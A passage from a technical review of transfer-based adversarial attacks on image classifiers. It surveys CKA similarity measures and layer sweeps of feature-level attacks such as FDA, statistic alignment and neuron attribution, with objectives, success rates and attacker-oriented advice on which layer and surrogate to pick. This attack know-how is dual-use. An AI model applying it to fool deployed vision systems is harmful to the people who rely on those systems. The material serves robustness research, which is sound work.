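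Searching for the best-matching pair of layers can make networks look more similar than they are. Comparing a 16-block network with a 12-block network gives 192 pairs, and the highest of 192 chance scores will be higher than a typical one. Deeper networks have more pairs, so they look more similar for this reason alone unless the shuffled runs also take the maximum over all pairs.

### Moved subsets

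Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, take a set of activations, copy it, and move some of the images in the copy a long way in one direction. Let S be the subset that stays in place and ρ its share of the images, at most one half. As the distance grows, the CKA between original and copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\lVert \text{mean of } S \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x \rVert^2} \cdot \sqrt{D}$$

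where D is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary appreciably. The result also covers the case where only one image differs between the two sets. The first factor is then about 1/n, so with 10,000 images a single outlier can bring the score close to zero. The mechanism is the one in the three-image example: the move creates one direction with enormous variance, which then outweighs all the others.

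CKA can change greatly without any effect on classification. Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network and moved the representations of some images in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA between the original and moved versions quickly fell to about 0, but the same linear classifier still classified more than 90% of the images correctly in both. They then retrained a network to change its CKA scores while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all of its layers look alike under CKA, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%.

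High CKA scores can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues compared a normal CIFAR-10 network with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. CKA was fairly high in the early layers, yet the filters in the first two layers looked completely different. Kornblith and colleagues found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so the size of the effect depends on the set-up. The effect probably occurs because early layers change the image very little. If two layers both roughly preserve the arrangement of the pixels, their CKA will be high whatever their filters are. This similarity helps an attacker no more than the shared pixels do.

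Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general, and many of their manipulations are unlikely to arise by accident. It seems fair to use CKA to rank layers within a group of similarly trained networks, but much riskier to treat a particular value, such as 0.6, as the threshold for similarity.

### Shared classes

The most recent objection concerns the images used to compare networks. In 2026, one track of the Re-Align Challenge at the machine learning conference ICLR asked for 1,000 images that would make the representations of about 141 vision models as dissimilar as possible, as measured by CKA. The winning entry, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, used only images of dogs and their wild relatives.

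The activations can be split into X = M + W, where M gives each image the average activations of its class and W holds its deviation from that average. If the images come from many different classes, such as dogs, cars and furniture, the differences between class averages dominate XXᵀ. Any two competent classifiers then get a high CKA because both separate dogs from cars. If all images belong to one class, every row of M is the same, so subtracting the column means removes M and leaves only W, which is where models differ.

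The entry that used dog pictures had a mean CKA of about 0.45 across the models. This score overstates the effect of using dogs, because the team also searched thousands of dog pictures for the ones that lowered it most. The opposite track of the Re-Align Challenge asked for the 20 most similar models, and the top score was 0.73, for a group of closely related convolutional networks (*Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*). *Dogs aren’t Cars*, a workshop paper on the winning entries, reports that the models with the lowest capacity agreed most closely. It suggests that they lack the capacity to develop their own representations and rely on what the task requires.

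Shared class structure is a nuisance when testing whether two networks represent the world in the same way. It is much less of a problem for an attacker, who wants to move the image out of its class. Directions that separate the classes in both networks are good ones to push along. But ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds, and an untargeted attack succeeds if it turns one breed into another, which relies on the fine distinctions on which the models disagree.

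Class structure gets stronger towards the output, so it should raise CKA most in the late layers. If CKA still falls with depth on images from many classes, agreement on finer detail probably falls faster.

### Agreement at every depth

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, measured similarity at every depth without using CKA. They trained pairs of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19 networks on ImageNet, with the two members of each pair differing only in their random seed. From each feature map they took the value at the centre. They then fitted a mapping from the activations of one network to those of the other and measured the correlation between the mapped and actual values, using five-fold cross-validation. There were three kinds of mapping, from most to least flexible:

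- **Linear regression** allows any linear mapping. A high score means that one layer contains the information in the other.
- **Procrustes** allows only rotations and reflections, so the arrangement of the images has to match as well.
- **Permutation** only allows reordering the neurons, so individual neurons have to match. For layers of different widths there is a softer version.

On all three measures, agreement was highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth. Procrustes scores were nearly as high as linear regression scores, so most of the difference between two runs is a rotation. The lowest permutation scores were between 0.20 and 0.29, so Kapoor and colleagues' statement that agreement in deeper layers stays above 0.5 can't be true of that measure. The table shows the range of these scores across the layers of each network, before and after a random rotation of one network's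 activations.

| Network | Permutation score | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 |
| VGG-16 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 |

Rotating the neurons' axes lowered the scores, which wouldn't happen if those axes were arbitrary. Individual neurons therefore represent similar things in the two networks, at least to some extent. One likely reason is the ReLU function in these networks, which sets negative activations to zero. A rotation that keeps all possible non-negative activations non-negative can only reorder the neurons, so the features of ReLU networks can't be rotated freely. The vision transformer that Kapoor and colleagues tested uses a smoother function, and rotation didn't change its scores. Attacks that pick out single channels, like the one Huang and colleagues used in 2018, may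 therefore depend on a match between neurons that transformers don't have.

The decline with depth was the same for networks trained on CIFAR-100, for ResNet-50s trained without labels, and for the class token of the vision transformer. In a convolutional network the later layers are wider, and fitting a mapping between wide layers takes more images, which could by itself lower the scores of the later layers. The transformer's layers all have the same width, so width can't explain its decline.

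Most of the agreement appeared during the first epoch (the first pass through the training images), long before the networks reached their best accuracy. The first convolutional layers hardly changed with training, and some pairs became slightly less similar. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that most of the similarity comes from the images and the architecture, and little from the finished solution to the task, though they allow that their measures might miss subtle later changes. If they are right, two networks may share a feature that neither needs for classification.

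They also tested the networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, inverted colours and added noise. Agreement between networks stayed about the same in the early layers but fell in the deeper ones. In the last hidden layer, agreement was lowest on the sets that the networks classified worst, while the first layer showed almost no such relationship. Adversarial images also differ from the training images, so agreement on clean photographs may overstate how similarly two networks respond to an attack, particularly in the deep layers. This is only a guess, because most of the 17 alterations are far more visible than an adversarial perturbation and none is designed to exploit a network's weaknesses.

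### No peak in the middle

Independently trained networks become steadily less similar from the first layers to the last. This undermines the usual explanation for attacking a middle layer, because similarity doesn't peak there. If similarity alone determined how well attacks transfer, the first layer would be the best one to attack.

Under the 2018 hypothesis, the attack should use the last shared layer, which avoids this problem. But similarity declines gradually, so which layer that is depends on the threshold and the measure. With a threshold of 0.5, all the layers would count as shared under linear regression, but only some would under the permutation scores. Shared features can still be part of the explanation if something else gets more favourable with depth, so that the best layer is a compromise between the two.

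Some of the findings behind this conclusion have broader support than others. The match between layers at similar depths is well supported. Kapoor and colleagues found it with both Procrustes and the softer permutation score, between two runs of one architecture and between different convolutional architectures. Early layers also agree strongly under every measure, from correlations of single neurons to CKA, although part of this agreement exists before training. Agreement declines towards the output for all three mappings, but the neuron matching of Li and colleagues was worst at the fourth layer and recovered somewhat at the fifth. None of these curves peaks in the middle. The pattern of block outputs and interiors in ResNets has less support, since Kornblith and colleagues report it only for CKA.

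Agreement between similarity measures doesn't prove that two networks are alike, because the measures can all miss the same differences. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and changed how the neurons were organised into functional groups. CKA, Procrustes and a third common measure all stayed the same, although the two kinds of network differed in which parts of the input influenced their answers. An attack follows the gradient, which depends on this kind of influence.

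### Why separately trained networks agree at all

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn similar representations across random seeds, widths, architectures and training objectives, and that the similarity grows as models get larger and better. The cause of this similarity matters for transfer attacks. If it is the task, the features that networks share should be the ones that determine the class. If it is the images and the architecture, shared features may be irrelevant to the class, and a surrogate should share fewer features with a target of a different architecture. CKA does show striking differences between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

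Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, make a mathematical case for the task. Their first theorem says that if two ReLU networks match up to a linear mapping at two adjacent layers, the individual neurons that matter for the task must match as well. The proof uses the kink in the ReLU function. Each neuron bends the network's response at the point where its input crosses zero, and a linear mapping can't remove or relocate a bend, so both networks must have the same ones. The share of neurons that match is at least

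$$\frac{m}{d}$$

where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the smallest number of useful neurons with which a network of this design could do the task equally well. If a task needs 300 neurons and the layer has 512, at least 59% of them have to match. Their second theorem says that if two such minimal networks match linearly at the last layer, they match at all the earlier ones too. Nothing in the theory gives the middle layers a special role.

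Its weak point for image classifiers is the assumption that networks are nearly minimal. A layer with ten times as many neurons as it needs has a guaranteed match of only 10%. The first-epoch result of Kapoor and colleagues is also evidence against the task being the main cause of the similarity. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) provides more evidence against it. Small networks with different training histories went through 10,000 further updates under common conditions. Their accuracies then differed by a quarter of a percentage point on average, at about 98.5%, but their internal representations were still measurably different and they disagreed on 2.7% of predictions. Two networks can evidently do a task about equally well without doing it in the same way, at least when the task is this easy.

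Whether larger models converge is also disputed. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024 is that models become more alike as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues found that the trend largely disappeared for CKA and similar global measures after they corrected for chance. It remained for a measure of whether two models give an image the same nearest neighbours, which is much less prone to inflation because its chance level depends on the number of neighbours and not on the width of the layer. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the trend in CKA can disappear because of how the correction handles the maximum over layers. The trend kept its direction when they compared models at a fixed depth, but they regard global convergence as an open question. Both papers compare vision models with language models,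 so they have limited bearing on two image classifiers trained on the same photographs.

Shi and colleagues also suggest why results conflict. Similarity measures differ in strictness, so two networks can pass a loose test and fail a strict one, as the linear and permutation scores above show. They argue that which tests a pair passes reliably depends on the training procedure and objective. They prove this only for very simple models, and some of their predictions failed on real networks. But *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) provides related evidence from 64 vision models and 23 sets of images. The training objective had a large effect on whether similarities carried over from one set to another, while architecture and model size had little. An attacker choosing a surrogate may therefore benefit from considering how the target was probably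 trained as well as its architecture. The study compared only one late representation per model, so it doesn't show which layer to choose.

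## Layer sweeps on convolutional and residual networks

Layer sweeps on convolutional networks show that transfer success often peaks at an intermediate layer, although similarity between separately trained networks falls with depth and has no such peak. Attacking a well-chosen hidden layer nearly always beats attacking the class scores, but the best layer can be anywhere from the start of the network to its last few blocks. The sweeps therefore support a narrower claim than the advice to attack the middle, which is still current. Wang and colleagues repeat in their 2026 review that intermediate features hold more semantic information that architectures share.

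### Small class detectors at every layer

The most informative early sweep used the Feature Distribution Attack (FDA), which Inkawhich and colleagues published in 2020. This targeted attack is designed to make the activations at one hidden layer look like those of the chosen class.

To do this, the attacker first needs to know what the chosen class looks like at that layer. Inkawhich and colleagues froze the surrogate and trained a small separate network, a class detector, for each combination of layer and class. The detector g takes the activations at layer l, passes them through two hidden layers of 200 neurons, and outputs the probability that the image belongs to class c. The attacker then joins the detector to the lower part of the surrogate and solves

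$$\max_{x'} \; g_{l,c}(F_l(x')) + \eta\,\frac{\lVert F_l(x') - F_l(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert F_l(x)\rVert_2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The first term moves the activations towards the chosen class. The second moves them away from their starting values, much like the distance objective of Naseer and colleagues. The second term helps a lot even though its weight η is only 10⁻⁶. One likely reason is that the attack steps along the sign of the gradient. When the detector's confidence is near its maximum, its gradient becomes small, and even a tiny second term can determine the direction of the step. The attack does not use the surrogate's layers above l.

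The sweep used only ten of ImageNet's classes, among them goose, bulldog, cannon and parachute, because a detector for every class at every layer would have required a lot of computation. It covered 14 depths of DenseNet-121, 14 of ResNet-50 and 10 of VGG-19, for a total of 380 detectors. Each network served as surrogate against the other two. Inkawhich and colleagues perturbed every validation image of the ten classes toward each of the other nine, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, and counted only images that both the surrogate and the target network had classified correctly.

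The best layers were:

- **DenseNet-121, layer 7 of the sweep.** This is the last dense layer of the third stage. Images made there reached the chosen class 34% of the time, averaged over the two target models.
- **ResNet-50, layer 8.** This is the fifth of the six blocks in the third stage, and the average was 18%.
- **VGG-19, layer 5.** This is the second convolution of the fifth stage, and the average was 2.3%.

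The VGG-19 peak is much less certain than the other two. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so there were at most 4,500 attacks on each target model, and a 2.3% success rate is at most about 100 successes. The sweep also skipped VGG-19's first eight convolutions, because disturbing them had little effect on classification. It would have missed a peak in those layers, though one seems unlikely.

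Inkawhich and colleagues then trained detectors for all 1,000 classes, but only at the best layers of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50. The table shows the share of images that the target model put in the chosen class and, in brackets, the share it misclassified in any way. The first row is a momentum attack on the class scores. The "source" variant of FDA also lowers the detector's output for the image's original class, and the "distance" variant uses the objective above.

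| Attack | DenseNet-121 → VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, class scores | 1.4% (48.6%) | 2.2% (45.5%) | 2.9% (44.3%) | 1.3% (46.7%) |
| FDA, detector only | 15.5% (64.9%) | 18.1% (64.3%) | 12.6% (56.4%) | 6.9% (54.6%) |
| FDA, source | 21.7% (91.9%) | 23.4% (91.9%) | 15.9% (87.3%) | 10.2% (85.3%) |
| FDA, distance | 29.0% (81.2%) | 30.9% (81.7%) | 24.3% (82.6%) | 15.9% (78.9%) |

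The hidden-layer attack succeeds 8 to 21 times as often as the attack on the class scores. This is strong evidence that those two layers are good layers to attack, and their advantage is evidently not specific to the ten classes. It doesn't show that they are the best layers, because nobody repeated the sweep with 1,000 classes.

### The statistic-alignment sweep

A later attack avoids the nuisance of training a detector for every class by using a single image of the chosen class as a guide, as the Activation Attack had already done. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, object that the distance the Activation Attack minimises depends on where things are in the picture. If the cat in the original image is on the left and the dog in the guide image is on the right, the attack needlessly moves features across the image.

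Their remedy is to compare statistics that ignore position. At each of the M positions in a layer's feature maps, the activations form a vector with one number per map. Call these vectors sᵢ for the adversarial image and tⱼ for the guide. The paper's best version measures the difference between the two sets with a quadratic kernel, which works out as

$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} s_i s_i^\top - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} t_j t_j^\top \Big\rVert_F^2$$

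Each of the two averages is a table of how strongly every pair of feature maps is active together. Moving the dog to the other side of the picture barely changes the table.

Gao and colleagues swept the layers of four surrogates, DenseNet-121, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3, and tested the attacks from each on the other three. They used 5,000 images that all four networks classify correctly, and ran each attack for 20 steps with a perturbation budget of 0.07, or about 18/255. They chose the target, a wrong class, either at random or by its rank in the surrogate's confidence. Success depended heavily on rank. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the attack reached the second-ranked class 38.0% of the time, the tenth 21.1% and the last 1.7%.

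When the chosen class was the runner-up, attacks from DenseNet-121 transferred better with deeper layers, almost to the end of the network. Gao and colleagues report that the strongest attacks for Inception-v3, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 come from "optimal middle layers".

The results for random classes are noisier. Images made on Inception-v3 were classified as the chosen class between 0.70% and 0.86% of the time, or 35 to 43 images out of 5,000. Sampling error alone is about 0.13 percentage points at that level, so neighbouring layers can easily change rank by chance. For VGG-19, the attack did slightly worse than a momentum attack on the class scores, even at its best layer.

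Gao and colleagues say that the choice of class doesn't affect how transfer varies with depth, but their best layers differ between random classes and the runner-up class. For ResNet-50, the best layer is block 12 of 16 for random classes and block 15 for the runner-up. An appendix lists the random-class layers for the runner-up setting too, probably by mistake, since the 37.98% it gives for DenseNet-121 against ResNet-50 is the figure the main text reports for a different layer.

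### Inception-v3 and untargeted attacks

Both of these sweeps were targeted. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, swept Inception-v3 with an untargeted one. Their attack estimates how much each neuron at layer l contributes to the correct answer. It starts from a black image, brightens it in 30 steps until it becomes the real one, and averages the gradient of the correct class with respect to each neuron along the way. With w for these average gradients, the attack then solves

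$$\min_{x'} \; \sum_j w_j \,\big(F_l(x')_j - F_l(0)_j\big)$$

where F_l(0) is the layer's response to the black image. This suppresses neurons that support the correct class and strengthens neurons that oppose it. The distance objective of Naseer and colleagues would disturb both kinds indiscriminately.

Using Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Zhang and colleagues compared two early convolutions, a middle pair (the last convolution before the Inception modules and the first module, Mix5b), and two deep modules (Mix6a and Mix7a). The deep modules were best at fooling Inception-v3 itself, but the middle pair transferred best to other networks. An attacker who chose the layer by its success on the surrogate would therefore get weaker transfer.

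In the paper's main results, attacks on the class scores again transferred poorly. On 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255, the momentum attack fooled the surrogate, Inception-v3, 100% of the time but three other networks only 32.7% to 41.1% of the time. The attack on the Mix5b layer fooled the surrogate on 98.1% of images and the same three networks on 77.1% to 85.0%.

A more recent sweep of Inception-v3, in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025), gave similar results. The method also weights neurons by their gradients, but averages the gradients over images that have been mixed with pieces of other images and altered in the frequency domain. Transfer rose with depth up to the last convolution before the Inception modules, changed little from there to Mix6a, and fell sharply in later layers. Any layer in that middle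 range therefore seems to be a good choice for attacking Inception-v3.

### Where "the middle" is

Converting these layers to relative depth shows how loosely researchers use the word "middle". The table also includes an ImageNet sweep of DenseNet-121 with the Activation Attack and a second FDA sweep. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) ran the second FDA sweep with new detectors built from convolutions in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*. For VGG-19, relative depth is measured over all 19 weighted layers. For Inception-v3, it is measured over the eleven modules in the public code, and the sweeps use that code's layer names. Two of the eleven modules halve the resolution. The layout given earlier for Inception-v3 has ten modules.

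| Surrogate | Attack | Best layer | Relative depth | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | FDA | block 12 of 16 | 0.75 | 14 |
| | FDA, new detectors | block 12 | 0.75 | 14 |
| | Statistic alignment, random class | block 12 | 0.75 | 14 |
| | Statistic alignment, runner-up | block 15 | 0.94 | 7 |
| DenseNet-121 | Activation Attack | dense layer 18 of 58 | 0.31 | 28 |
| | FDA | dense layer 42 | 0.72 | 14 |
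| | FDA, new detectors | dense layer 36 | 0.62 | 14 |
| | Statistic alignment, random class | dense layer 56 | 0.97 | 7 |
| | Statistic alignment, runner-up | dense layer 54 | 0.93 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | FDA | convolution 14 | 0.74 | 14 |
| | Statistic alignment, random class | convolution 13 | 0.68 | 14 |
| | Statistic alignment, runner-up | pooling after convolution 16 | 0.84 | 7 |
| Inception-v3 | Statistic alignment, random class | module 6 of 11 | 0.55 | 17 |
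| | Statistic alignment, runner-up | module 9 | 0.82 | 8 |
| | Neuron attribution | last convolution before the modules, and module 1 | 0 and 0.09 | 35 for module 1 |

Zhang and colleagues call Mix5b, at a relative depth of 0.09, a middle layer, while Gao and colleagues use the term for layers between 0.82 and 0.94. Only one of the best layers in the table lies between 0.4 and 0.6, where most people would look for the middle. An attacker who followed the usual advice literally and chose block 8 of ResNet-50 would be four blocks before the best layer in three sweeps and seven blocks before it in the fourth.

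Relative depth is part of the problem because it depends on what one counts as a unit. Inception-v3 has five convolutions before its first module. Counting each of them as a unit changes the relative depths of the two best layers in the neuron-attribution sweep from 0 and 0.09 to 0.31 and 0.38.

### Stage boundaries and resolution

Resolution might describe the pattern better, since it doesn't depend on how one counts blocks. In the table, with a randomly chosen target class, FDA and statistic alignment work best at a resolution of 14 or 17 in eight of nine cases; the exception is DenseNet-121 with statistic alignment. With the runner-up class as the target, the best layer for all four surrogates is in the lowest-resolution part of the network, at 7 or 8. The untargeted neuron-attribution attack works best at 35 or higher.

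The Activation Attack on DenseNet-121 peaked at a resolution of 28, which looks like an exception but may fit the pattern because the evidence for this layer comes mainly from untargeted success. The attack caused misclassification of any kind 80.6% of the time, against 47.8% for the best attack on the class scores, but it reached the chosen class only 2.6% of the time, against 2.3%. The attacker's goal therefore seems to shift the best layer by about one stage in each case.

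This is weak evidence that the third stage itself matters. That stage takes up 38% of ResNet-50's blocks and 41% of DenseNet-121's layers, so even a layer picked at random would often land there. The eight matching cases also lie between 0.55 and 0.75 in relative depth, so relative depth describes them about as well. The two measures are hard to separate because designers tend to put the same resolutions at similar depths.

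ResNet-152 could show whether the peak stays at a fixed relative depth or follows stage boundaries. Its four stages have 3, 8, 36 and 3 blocks, so the second stage ends at a relative depth of 0.22, against 0.44 in ResNet-50, and the third ends at 0.94. A peak at a relative depth of 0.75 would fall at about block 38, well inside the third stage, whereas a rule based on stage boundaries would put it at block 46 or 47. Zhang and colleagues attacked the end of the second stage in a related version of ResNet-152, but they swept layers only on Inception-v3. The second FDA paper uses ResNet-152 as a target model but never as a surrogate.

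Attacks on several layers at once give weak evidence that stage boundaries are useful layers to attack. After finding the best single layer, the second FDA paper searched for the layer that best complements it, then a third, and so on up to five. For both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the second layer chosen was the last one of the second stage, though the search tried only 16 of DenseNet-121's 58 layers, so the exact match may be partly luck. When the attack was transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, its success rate rose from 19.4% with one layer to 38.6% with five, and to 57.9% when it also used the class scores. This suggests that layers at different depths contribute different things to a transferable perturbation.

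### What counts as a layer in a residual network

In VGG-19, each layer replaces the activations of the one below, so "attack layer 14" has a clear meaning. In a residual network the phrase is ambiguous. The sweeps of ResNet-50 use block outputs, which are running sums. Within a stage, leaving aside the ReLU after each addition, the output of the k-th block is

$$z_k = z_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

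where z₀ is the input to the stage, after re-projection to the new resolution, and rᵢ is the correction that block i adds. The change that an attack causes at that output is then

$$\Delta z_k = \Delta z_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Delta r_i$$

In three of the four sweeps, ResNet-50's best layer is block 12, the fifth block of the third stage. The output there is a sum of six terms: the contribution from the second stage and the corrections rᵢ from five blocks. A change in any of these terms can increase the attack's objective, so a peak at block 12 doesn't show that the features computed in block 12 are the ones that transfer. Testing that would require attacking each correction rᵢ separately.

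Neighbouring block outputs are so alike that attacks on them should give similar results, and one small comparison fits this. In the *Supplemental Material* to their Activation Attack paper, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) attacked two adjacent layers of MobileNetV2, a small network that also has skip connections. ResNet-50 assigned the resulting images to the chosen class 72.7% and 72.6% of the time. A difference of one block, as between blocks 12 and 13, therefore means little.

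Each DenseNet layer appends 32 feature maps to the earlier ones, so the overlap between layers can be counted exactly. A "layer" can mean either the 32 new maps or the whole stack so far. Inkawhich and colleagues use "the output of the truncated model", which suggests the stack. At the end of the third stage, the stack holds 1,024 maps, and the first 832 are the whole stack at dense layer 36, the best layer in the second FDA sweep. The two FDA sweeps chose layers six apart, but if both attacked the whole stack, 81% of the maps at the later layer were also attacked at the earlier one. The second sweep also chose its layer with only 200 images. If each image gave one attack, a success rate of 20% would vary by about three points by chance, which is probably enough to explain the difference.

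Skip connections also change the gradient that the attacker follows back to the pixels. Let Jᵢ be the matrix of derivatives of block i's correction with respect to its input. The derivative of the stage's output with respect to its input is then

$$\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial z_0} = (I + J_k)(I + J_{k-1})\cdots(I + J_1)$$

Multiplying this out gives one term for every route through the stage, from the one that skips every block (the identity matrix I) to the one that passes through all of them. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* reports that skip connections make it easier to produce highly transferable images. The skip gradient method exploits this by multiplying each Jᵢ by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.5 and five blocks, the route through all five keeps only 1/32 of its weight, while the route that skips every block keeps its full weight.

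The second FDA paper tested this method as a baseline for targeted attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. The method raised the success rate of a momentum attack on the class scores from 3.0% to 4.5%. Moving the objective to block 12 and using a class detector gave 19.4%. The skip connections help, but most of the gain in targeted attacks comes from the hidden-layer objective.

### Does the best layer depend on the target model?

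Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, were the first to report that the best layer to attack hardly depends on the target model. When they plotted transfer success against the depth of the attacked layer, the curve had the same shape for every target model they used. An attacker could therefore attack each layer of a surrogate, measure transfer to a second network of their own, and use the best layer against the real target.

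The success rate at a given layer depends on the target model. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and the layer held fixed, the second FDA attack reached the chosen class 35.3% of the time on DenseNet-201, a deeper member of the same family, and 10.7% of the time on MobileNetV2.

The finding has held up in later sweeps, but the number of combinations is small:

- **2019, Activation Attack.** Two surrogates with two target models each on CIFAR-10, and a single pair on ImageNet.
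- **2020, FDA.** Three surrogates with two target models each on ImageNet.
- **2021, statistic alignment.** Four surrogates with three target models each on ImageNet.

That makes 23 pairs, and all of the networks are convolutional. The papers also judge the shapes by eye and don't report measurements such as how far the best layer moves from one target to the next. Other experiments are consistent with the claim but don't test it, because a different layer might have worked better. The 2019 supplement attacked five target models trained on photographs of house numbers, using layers chosen in advance instead of a full sweep. The second FDA paper searched for layers against one target model and reused them on three others, where they worked well.

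Luo and colleagues found a mild exception when they attacked networks that had seen adversarial images during training. Transfer from Inception-v3 to these networks began to decline slightly after the last convolution before the Inception modules, while transfer to ordinary networks did not decline this early. They chose Mix5b as a compromise between the two groups. The difference is small, but it shows that a target's training can affect how transfer varies with layer.

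The fixed peak is some evidence against the idea that a layer transfers best because a particular pair of networks still shares its features there. On that explanation, if ResNet-50's features diverged from VGG-19's at an earlier layer than from DenseNet-121's, the peak should come earlier for VGG-19. But the evidence isn't decisive. If ResNet-50's similarity to every other convolutional network declines with depth at about the same rate, the peak would stay in place even if sharing were the cause.

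The best layer depends on how the surrogate was trained as well as on its architecture. With the Activation Attack, DenseNet-121's best layer on CIFAR-10 was the last dense layer, where the attack made ResNet-50 predict the chosen class 75.1% of the time. On ImageNet, the best was dense layer 18. In the second FDA paper, ResNet-50's best layer also moved, from block 12 to block 14, when the network was trained on just 15 broad classes built from ImageNet. The target model in that search had also learned only those 15 classes, so either network could be responsible for the shift.

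In both of these cases the best layer moved towards the output. The tunnel results of Harun and colleagues would suggest the opposite, since training on fewer classes made the decline start earlier in their experiments. The conflict may arise because they measured how useful features are for unfamiliar data, whereas these attacks start from images of classes the surrogate knows. Either way, the best layer found on one set of weights is an unreliable guide to the best layer for the same architecture trained on different data.

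## Why transfer rises and then falls with depth

In most sweeps, transfer rises with the depth of the attacked layer and then falls. Declining agreement between networks could explain the fall but not the rise, so something else must improve with depth. The FDA paper suggests that class concepts take shape gradually and that the last layers then tailor them to one particular network. The ILA paper explains the same curve by the geometry of its attack. Another possibility is that agreement falls while a layer's influence on the predicted class grows, and that transfer is best where the two balance. Much of the evidence is correlational, and some of the most useful tests come from work meant only to build a stronger attack.

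### Task-specific and model-specific features

According to Inkawhich and colleagues, the layers up to the peak build features that any network would need for the task, and the layers after it adapt those features to one network's output. An attack on an early layer therefore has no class concept to aim at, while an attack on a late layer exploits details that the target lacks. They looked for evidence of this change beyond attack success by using the small class detectors from their sweep to track what happens inside a network.

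One measurement compares the detectors at a layer with the surrogate's final answer. For each of 500 images, Inkawhich and colleagues collected the raw scores of the ten detectors at layer l and the surrogate's own scores for the same ten classes, and turned both sets into probabilities. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets match and grows as they differ:

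$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g_l(x)) \;\|\; \mathrm{softmax}(f(x))\big)$$

A high correlation here means a low divergence. Detectors at early layers hardly correlated with the surrogate's output, while those at late layers correlated strongly. In all three surrogates, the correlation began to climb sharply just after the layer that transferred best. Detectors at the best layer can therefore recognise a class without yet reproducing the surrogate's pattern of confidence.

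This evidence is limited because the last layer in the sweep is the class scores themselves, so the correlation has to rise towards the output. The measurement also involves only one network at a time. Late detectors in ResNet-50 might match its output because they have become specific to that network, or because they have become accurate, as they would in any good network. Comparing them with DenseNet-121's output as well would help to distinguish these explanations, but Inkawhich and colleagues did not do this.

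They suggest that late detectors overfit to the surrogate's architecture. That can't be the full explanation, because one of their untargeted attacks used no detector. It only pushed the activations away from their clean values, and with DenseNet-121 as surrogate it was the best untargeted attack by a small margin. The best layers for targeted attacks also worked well for the untargeted ones.

Inkawhich and colleagues also used the detectors to measure how separable the classes are. They counted how many tiny FDA steps an image needed before a detector's confidence in a given class reached 99.9%. Separability is the average count for reaching a different class minus the average count for reaching the image's own class. DenseNet-121 generally had the most separable classes and VGG-19 by far the least, which matches their ranking as surrogates. But two unrelated rankings of three networks would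 match one time in six by chance. The measurement is itself an FDA attack on the surrogate, so it isn't independent of the attack it is supposed to explain.

### How far the disturbance travels

A third measurement, disruption, is the increase in a detector's probability for the chosen class c when the attacker perturbs the image:

$$p(c \mid F_l(x')) - p(c \mid F_l(x))$$

Inkawhich and colleagues had trained detectors for all three networks, so they could compute disruption at every depth of both the surrogate and the target. Images made on the best layers caused high disruption throughout the target. Images made on the surrogate's last layers caused the largest disruption at the end of the surrogate, but not necessarily at the end of the target. When VGG-19 was the surrogate, disruption in the targets never exceeded about 40%, compared with about 80% for the other two surrogates.

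High disruption in the target's last layers is nearly the same as a successful targeted attack, so finding it for the best attacks adds little. The results for early layers are more informative. Images made by attacking early layers resembled the chosen class in the target's early layers, but the resemblance faded in later ones. These images still caused many misclassifications, though rarely into the chosen class. Early disturbances therefore affect the output, but the attacker has little control over which class results. This is good evidence for the rising half of the curve, at least for targeted attacks.

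Inkawhich and colleagues also made saliency maps, which show the parts of an image to which a detector is most sensitive. In DenseNet-121, early detectors responded to large areas of the image. At the layers that transferred well, detectors were most sensitive to the regions that also mattered to the class scores. These are only a handful of maps judged by eye, but they fit the idea that an early layer doesn't yet hold a usable class concept.

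### Results that don't fit a changeover point

For DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet, the relative depth of the best layer ranges from 0.31 to 0.97 across attacks. If the peak marked a property of the surrogate's features, every attack on that surrogate should peak at the same depth. The features may still become more model-specific with depth, but the peak can't be a reliable sign of where this happens.

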